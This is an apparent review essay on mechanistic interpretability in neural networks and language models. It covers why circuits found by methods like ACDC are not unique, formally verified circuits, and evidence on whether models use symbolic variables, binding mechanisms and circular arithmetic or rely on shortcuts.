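Two circuits with different connections may still do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) examined this in five Pythia language models on a copying task, where the model should continue a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C" with D. They built the sequences from tokens in four frequency bands, from rare to common in the training data, plus a mixed control. They ran ACDC three times for each model and token set, which gave 75 circuits.

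The circuits differed between bands and were larger for rare tokens, which made them look specialised. But connections that appeared in only one band's circuit also helped on the other bands. In all but the smallest model, a core of connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of a circuit's performance. Swapping internal states between bands also didn't disrupt the task. ACDC even found different circuits when Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated it within a single band.

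Their explanation is that a model often has several routes for the same information. ACDC removes connections one at a time, so a small difference in the data can determine which of two redundant routes it keeps.

A negative result like this could also come from an insensitive test. To check, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two real mechanisms. One cue meant the network should copy from its input, and another meant it should answer from memorised pairs. Disabling parts of six networks confirmed that the two cues relied on different parts. The circuit tests then detected this difference in both structure and function. In the language models, the tests could still have missed accuracy effects smaller than about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, as well as differences inside a single component.

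The results also depend on how researchers evaluate a circuit. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of a selected component, including ones the search rejected. Keeping them all raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. It also hid that circuits with different connections were doing the same job.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied individual neurons in three language models with about one to two billion parameters. He used questions that take two steps to answer, such as Eiffel Tower to France, then France to Paris. For each question, he selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a question about the first step only. This made the model prefer the intermediate answer, such as France, in 28 of 32 cases. Replacing 12 random neurons never had this effect.

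He then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. Between one and eight neurons were enough to change the answer, depending on the question and the model. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common each changed the answer on their own.

Such subsets may be parts of one group whose members contribute to the same total, rather than rival mechanisms. Yavuz found that the neurons' effects mostly added up, which makes a single group the better description. If 12 neurons each push the answer by one unit and four units are enough to change it, any four will do, and there are 495 such sets. A single group would also fit his observation that separate subsets were more common when the model was less confident, since a smaller push is then enough. However, he chose the confidence cut-off after seeing some of the data.

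In another of his experiments, a group of 12 neurons passed several standard checks without carrying the relevant information. Setting them to zero reduced a model's preference for the right capital city by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing their activations with values from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing. The neurons had nearly the same activation for every question, so the model depended on that constant signal but did not use it to tell one capital from another.

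### Circuits with provable guarantees

Most circuit tests check a finite sample of inputs, and a circuit that passes may not match the network on inputs just outside the sample. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead prove agreement over a whole region of inputs. They place a copy of the circuit next to the full network, give both the same input, and use a verification program to try to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a set tolerance. When searching for a circuit, they remove a part only if the program can prove this for the circuit without it.

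They compared this with an ordinary search on four small image networks:

| Image task | Ordinary circuits that held over the whole region | Proven circuits | Average size, ordinary and proven | Average time, ordinary and proven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 100% | 16.5 and 19.2 | 0.2 s and 2,971 s |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 100% | 12.6 and 15.8 | 0.3 s and 612 s |
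| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 100% | 28.9 and 29.6 | 0.1 s and 991 s |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 100% | 5.8 and 6.8 | 0.01 s and 180 s |

The proven circuits are only slightly larger, so the main drawback is the computing time. Verification is still impractical for the largest current models. Hadad and colleagues can also guarantee agreement when the activations outside the circuit vary over a range, rather than being fixed at zero or at their average.

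A guarantee of agreement doesn't make a circuit unique, as their XOR example shows. A network has six parts, and its output is true when an odd number of them are true:

$$v_1=x_2,\quad v_2=v_3=x_1,\quad v_4=v_5=x_1\oplus x_2,\quad v_6=x_2\oplus x_2,$$

where $\oplus$ means XOR. The two copies of $x_1$ cancel, as do the two copies of $x_1\oplus x_2$, and $v_6$ is always false, so the output is simply $x_2$.

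The circuit containing only $v_1$ gives this output exactly. So does the circuit containing $v_2$ and $v_4$, since $x_1\oplus(x_1\oplus x_2)=x_2$. These two circuits share no parts, and neither works if any of its parts is removed. A search that removes one part at a time could also stop at $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$, because removing any one of these breaks the circuit, even though it would still work with both $v_2$ and $v_3$ removed.

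Hadad and colleagues prove that such a search avoids this trap if adding parts to a working circuit can never break it. Their guarantees ensure that it can't, under certain conditions on the inputs and activations. The search then finds a circuit from which no set of parts can be removed without breaking it, though this may not be the smallest such circuit. Choosing the smallest would favour $v_1$ here because it is simpler, but that would not be evidence that the full network ignores the other parts.

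### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Méloux and colleagues consider the pragmatic reply that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it lets people predict and control a system. Wu and colleagues used this argument to defend linear swaps against the objection about dormant pathways. Physics has a precedent in the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe a system in different terms but make the same predictions.

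The reply works well for explanations that agree under every intervention. It makes no difference whether a researcher labels a neuron "at least one" or labels it "neither" with the values reversed. It also matters little which copy of a duplicated signal a diagram shows, as long as the diagram doesn't imply that the other copy does nothing.

It works less well when explanations agree only on the cases someone has tested. In the network with neurons $u$ and $v$, both readings correctly predict every answer while the network is undamaged. Suppose damage then fixes $u$ at 2. If $u$ means "both", the network should always answer "false". If $u$ means "at least one", the network should answer "true" unless both inputs are on, and it does. Someone who relied on the "both" reading would therefore mispredict three of the four answers.

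Requiring an explanation to give prediction and control is already a strict standard if it covers interventions and damage as well as normal use. It rules out many of the competing explanations in the XOR experiments without assuming in advance that only one is right. Méloux and colleagues also suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and to justify leaving out any component. The conditions that Palumbo and colleagues applied to the 2-SAT transformer partly do this, since they compare an explanation with the network's intermediate states as well as its answers. Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one in their networks, and they doubt that a difference of one neuron is a good reason to reject an otherwise equal explanation.

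## The same tests on language models

A large language model is trained to predict the next token in a vast amount of text, not to learn one particular rule, as a small network trained on parity is. Learning a logical rule therefore helps only if it improves those predictions. A shortcut that covers the common cases also improves them, and a model may learn both the rule and the shortcut.

Most of the experiments below use nonsense words, random tokens or arbitrary pairings, because nobody can check all of the training text and these are unlikely to appear in it. Even with these inputs, a probe can detect a problem's format instead of the reasoning needed to solve it, and separate groups of neurons in one model can each be enough to change its answer.

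### Learning a nonsense word from examples

The task of working out what "wudsy" means comes from a 2016 experiment in which Piantadosi and colleagues tested people on 112 rules. Thirty-four of the rules combine features using operators such as AND, OR, NOT and XOR. The remaining 78 also depend on the other objects in the set, as in "the only blue object".

Loo and colleagues turned the pictures into text such as "medium blue rectangle". A model labelled one set of up to five objects at a time, with the correct labels for all earlier sets in its prompt. Each rule had 25 sets, or about 75 objects. The table gives the percentage of correct labels on the last quarter of the objects, when a learner has the most evidence.

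| | Rules about one object's features | Rules that depend on other objects |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 98.7 | 73.7 |
| Gemma 7B | 96.9 | 78.4 |
| People | 93.2 | 79.2 |

Both models are several generations old, so these figures give little idea of what current models can do, but they show that a network trained on text can perform about as well as people on this task.

Loo and colleagues tested whether a language model also makes the same mistakes as people. They fine-tuned Gemma 7B, adjusting about 2% of its weights to match the share of people who called each object "wudsy". On new lists of objects, its answers explained 84.8% of the variation in human answers. The researchers compared Gemma with a Bayesian model that has built-in logical operators, forms candidate rules from them and weighs each rule by how well it fits the examples. Researchers had also fitted the Bayesian model to human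 answers, but Gemma's answers were closer to people's on most rules.

Getting the rules right doesn't explain this match. When Loo and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma on the correct labels instead, its accuracy reached 92.7%, but the model explained only 57.6% of the variation in human answers.

The match was about as good on 20 rules left out of the fine-tuning, although some of these were hardly new. One was "circle XOR (not blue)", which is true of the same objects as "not (circle XOR blue)", a rule the fine-tuning included. On two rules about majority and minority features, which had no counterpart in the fine-tuning, the tuned model behaved almost exactly like the original. So the effect of fine-tuning carried over to new combinations of familiar parts, but hardly at all to rules with new parts.

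### Stated rules

Loo and colleagues also had GPT-4 state its rule. For the 34 simpler rules, its final statement fitted every label 44.1% of the time, compared with 82.4% for the Bayesian model's best rule. GPT-4 tended to list cases, describing "small and blue" as "small blue (circle or rectangle or triangle)", which is correct but longer than necessary. It found none of the three XOR rules. For "circle XOR blue", it offered circles that were large and green or medium and yellow, which fitted 71% of the labels.

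GPT-4's labels agreed with its stated rule 96.3% of the time, and Loo and colleagues take this as evidence that both come from one internal representation. But GPT-4 was told to give the rule before the labels, so it could have based its labels on the rule it had just written. Having to state a rule also lowered its accuracy on the simpler rules from 98.7% to 93.4%, so it may label objects differently when it doesn't have to state one.

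None of these experiments examined activations. Loo and colleagues call their evidence inconclusive on whether the language model uses different operators from the Bayesian model or searches through rules differently.

### A search for the operators

The Brown University thesis *Compositional Representations of Logic in Large Language Models* (2025) set out to find logical operators inside a model, but most of its finished results concern the rules a model states. In its tests, a small Llama 3.1 model had to label a new object and then state the rule.

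In the first finished test, replacing the new object with another that should get the same label changed the stated rule about 80% of the time. If the model had one fixed rule, its output should have stated that rule in both cases. However, the thesis does not report how often the stated rule changes when the same prompt is repeated.

In the second experiment, the experimenters reversed the model's label before it stated the rule, and the rule changed about 90% of the time, so the stated rule depends on the label. The result is weaker evidence against a stored rule, because a model trying to fit all the labels it sees would have to revise its rule when one of them changed.

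The thesis also reports preliminary results from interchange interventions (patching), with one run each for the rules "not a circle" and "blue or a circle". Some patches changed the label, but none changed the stated rule, which suggests that the two depend on separate representations. Two runs are too few to establish this, and in the thesis's own comparison of models, small ones were poor at labelling and stating rules together.

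The tests for logical operators have no results yet. They would use a version of distributed alignment search to determine whether a language model computes "yellow XOR circle" in one step or builds it from simpler operators.

### Patterns of arbitrary words

The evidence is more direct for a simpler rule, the ABA and ABB patterns that Marcus and colleagues played to infants. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Yang, Campbell and colleagues gave Llama 3 70B two complete examples of a pattern and the start of a third, all made of random tokens. The model completed the third correctly 95% of the time.

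They patched activations between prompts like these:

| Prompt | Pattern | Next word |
|---|---|---|
| cat pen cat, sun tap sun, fog box | ABA | fog |
| pen cat cat, tap sun sun, box fog | ABB | fog |

The answer to both prompts is "fog". If a patch from the second prompt into the first carried only a particular word, the answer should stay the same. If it carried the abstract instruction "repeat the second item", the answer should change to "box", the second item in the first prompt's unfinished example.

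Patches in two parts of the model shifted its output towards "box". Together with a similar test for particular words, they led Yang and colleagues to propose a mechanism with three steps:

1. In early layers, attention heads compare the words in each complete example and mark the third word as a repeat of the first or the second.
2. In middle layers, other heads use these marks to predict which item the unfinished example should repeat.
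3. In later layers, a third group of heads finds the word in that position and makes it the output.

Removing the most important heads of any one kind quickly reduced the probability of the correct answer to zero. Removing the least important heads from the same layers had a similar effect only when almost all the heads were gone. The model has something like a variable, since the mark can apply to any word and changing the mark changes the answer as the rule predicts.

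The outputs of the first two kinds of head still carried some information about the particular words, so the marks are not completely abstract. Yang and colleagues conclude that the model only approximates their account. They patched only prompts that the model had answered correctly, so the experiment does not explain the model's errors.

### What makes such variables appear

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, studied where this mechanism comes from by training small transformers from scratch on the same two patterns. They used small networks because nobody can retrain Llama on different text. They took the average difference between activations for ABA and ABB at the third word of the example, then added it to the activations for new prompts. When each network first reached 95% accuracy, they measured the flip rate, which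 is how often this addition produced the other pattern's answer.

| Different tokens in training | Rules in training | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 0% |
| 100 | 2 | 5% |
| 100 | 10 | 95% |
| 500 or more | 2 | close to 100% |

So networks with similar accuracy can differ in whether one change to their activations switches the rule for any word. When Li and Webb trained those with few tokens for much longer, the networks' flip rates eventually rose sharply, much as in grokking.

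The researchers also made a shortcut available by letting some tokens appear only as A and others only as B. When every token was restricted this way, accuracy on similar sequences stayed near its maximum, but the flip rate fell from 98% to almost zero. Networks trained this way on 100 tokens failed when the tokens swapped roles, which shows that they had relied on the tokens' usual roles.

A multilayer perceptron, which has no attention, reached a flip rate of 100% in all five runs. Li and Webb conclude that varied data matters more than architecture. But their measure detects only a direction that marks the rule regardless of the words, and they say that how the perceptron applies the rule is an open question. Even their transformers lacked the second and third kinds of head found in Llama, and appeared to apply the rule by rotating activations so that the right word ended up where the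 output layer reads it.

### Keeping track of who loves what

Binding means linking a name to a value so that either can be used to retrieve the other. A model needs it to answer "What does Ann love?" after reading a list of people and the foods they love. Earlier studies of short lists found that language models retrieve the answer by its position in the list. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested whether this also holds for longer lists.

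Their method separates three ways of retrieving an answer that agree on every ordinary question. Suppose the base prompt is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?" The source prompt is "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?" Copying the source's activations at the last token into the base run should have a different effect for each mechanism:

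| Mechanism | What the source run supplies | Answer in the base run |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | "second in the list" | jam |
| Lexical | "the food that goes with Ann" | ale |
| Reflexive | a pointer to the word "pie" | pie |

If the patch had no effect, the model would still answer "tea". The answer "pie" is ambiguous because it is also the source run's answer, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran another experiment to confirm that the pointer exists.

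In lists of 20 pairs or larger groups, position almost fully determined the answer near the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, the model relied more on the other two mechanisms. Position accounted for only about 20% of the answers there in the smallest Gemma 2 model tested, and many other answers came from nearby positions. The same pattern appeared in nine models from three families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. A causal model combining all three mechanisms predicted next-token probabilities with 95% agreement.

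Each mechanism could retrieve the answer on its own if it worked perfectly. The language model instead combines several unreliable ones, and how much each contributes depends on the answer's position in the list. An experimenter who tested only short lists would find the positional mechanism and could wrongly expect it to explain long ones.

The parts that matter can also differ between models. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) used prompts that said where two people live and asked about one of them. In Pythia 1B, removing a few attention heads chosen by their attention patterns lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 32.8%. In another model of similar size, removing heads chosen the same way changed accuracy by only 0.8 points. Attention to the relevant word therefore does not by itself show that a head helps produce the answer.

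### Adding months

Arithmetic has been the main test of whether language models use rules or collections of shortcuts. In 2024, Hu and colleagues found that transformers failed on a block of neighbouring sums left out of training, and argued that they add by relying on similar cases. The same year, Nikankin and colleagues described a "bag of heuristics" in pretrained models, made up of many neurons that each respond to a simple pattern in the numbers and make the answers that fit it more likely.

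*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studies how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It represents the months on a circle but does not use the method of the small networks that learned modular addition, which would be to rotate August halfway round.

The researchers first used distributed alignment search to find where the model combines the two inputs. For months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums, this happens in layer 18, at the last token. They then patched between tasks, copying activations from questions about months into ordinary sums. The model output the expected number, or that number plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and never output a month. Questions whose answer was March could give 3 or 15, depending on the total of the two inputs, so the model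 had not yet reduced that total to a month.

In the other direction, activations from an ordinary sum produced the matching month, weekday or hour at least 40% of the time. For months, this was about as accurate as the model's normal answers. These results are harder to attribute to the alignment map than a high score on a single task would be, because the researchers fitted the maps to each task separately, so the patches between tasks tested new predictions.

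Like the small networks, Llama adds by using positions on circles. Its circles repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 numbers, whatever the length of the cycle in the question. To see how they work together, suppose the model scores each candidate by the cosine of its angle from the correct sum, as in the clock method. If the sum is 14, the correct answer scores 1 on every circle, while some wrong answers score as follows:

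| Candidate | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 24 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 |
| 114 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The shortest circle separates neighbouring numbers the most, and the circle of 20 separates 14 from 24. No circle separates 14 from 114, which would explain the extra 100 in some patched answers. In ordinary sums, the model may use other information to determine the hundreds digit.

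Addition on the circle of 2 is XOR, as with the odd and even shuffles described earlier. Feucht and colleagues found two neurons for this circle that have opposite effects, one for odd sums and one for even sums. Setting both to zero shifted probability from the correct answer to its neighbours, as expected from the table. This method of addition also needs no separate carry variable, which is consistent with the earlier finding that removing an apparent carry variable hardly affected addition in the same model.

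In this layer, 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the total, do most of this computation. Setting them to zero lowered accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, whereas removing all the layer's other neurons lowered it only to 86%. In questions about hours, one of the 28 multiplies two signals. The first responds when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and the second responds when the number of hours to add is one more than a multiple of five.

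Viewed alone, that neuron looks like one of Nikankin and colleagues' heuristics. But the outputs of all the neurons for one circle add up to an arrow pointing at the correct position. Neurons that each implement a partial rule can therefore together carry out a general method of addition, so finding many narrow neurons does not rule one out. This doesn't refute the 2024 findings, which concerned other models and tasks.

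The account is still incomplete. Feucht and colleagues could steer answers by changing the positions on the circles only when they made the changes ten times as strong as the model's own signals, which may create states that the model never normally has. They also did not work out how later layers turn 14 into February. Some errors seem to come from this step, because when the model answered questions about months incorrectly, patching showed that it had computed the correct sum in 63% of interventions.

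### When a rule and a shortcut coexist

These results suggest that language models use a mixture of mechanisms that varies with the task. Llama uses something close to variables to complete ABA patterns, and it adds numbers with a general method built from narrow parts. Models answer binding questions with several overlapping mechanisms. The evidence on "wudsy" is almost entirely behavioural, so it is still unclear whether models use rules or shortcuts there. McCoy and colleagues successfully replaced a language model's vectors with symbolic encodings, but this does not settle the question, because a shortcut can also use well-organised information.

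Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, observed such a mixture forming in a transformer trained from scratch to read 17-line programs and report the value of a variable. For example, after "k = 2", "j = k" and "w = j", the value of w is 2. Answers required up to four such steps, and the programs contained irrelevant assignments.

The network began by guessing numbers, with about 12% accuracy. It then learned to give the number on the first or second line, which raised accuracy to 56% because long chains often start there. Much later, it learned to follow chains of any length in the task, and accuracy passed 99.9%.

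To find out what had happened to the shortcut, Wu and colleagues changed the starting number and patched its activations into the original run. When the number was on the first line, the network usually sent it straight to the end of the program, as it had before learning the general method. When the number was further down, the network passed it along the chain one variable at a time. They also found separate groups of directions for numbers and variable names. Swapping these groups had the predicted effect 92.17% of the time for numbers and 87.08% for names. The researchers had chosen the directions with classifiers, not by searching for swaps that worked, so the selection method could not have created these effects.

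This network has learned the general rule but still uses the shortcut where it works. Its accuracy on a random sample of programs would not show this. An experimenter who patched only programs with the answer on the first line might conclude that the network had never learned the rule. The same could happen with a language model, and nobody knows in advance which inputs its shortcuts cover. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the change of mechanism in binding only because they varied the answer's position across a long list.
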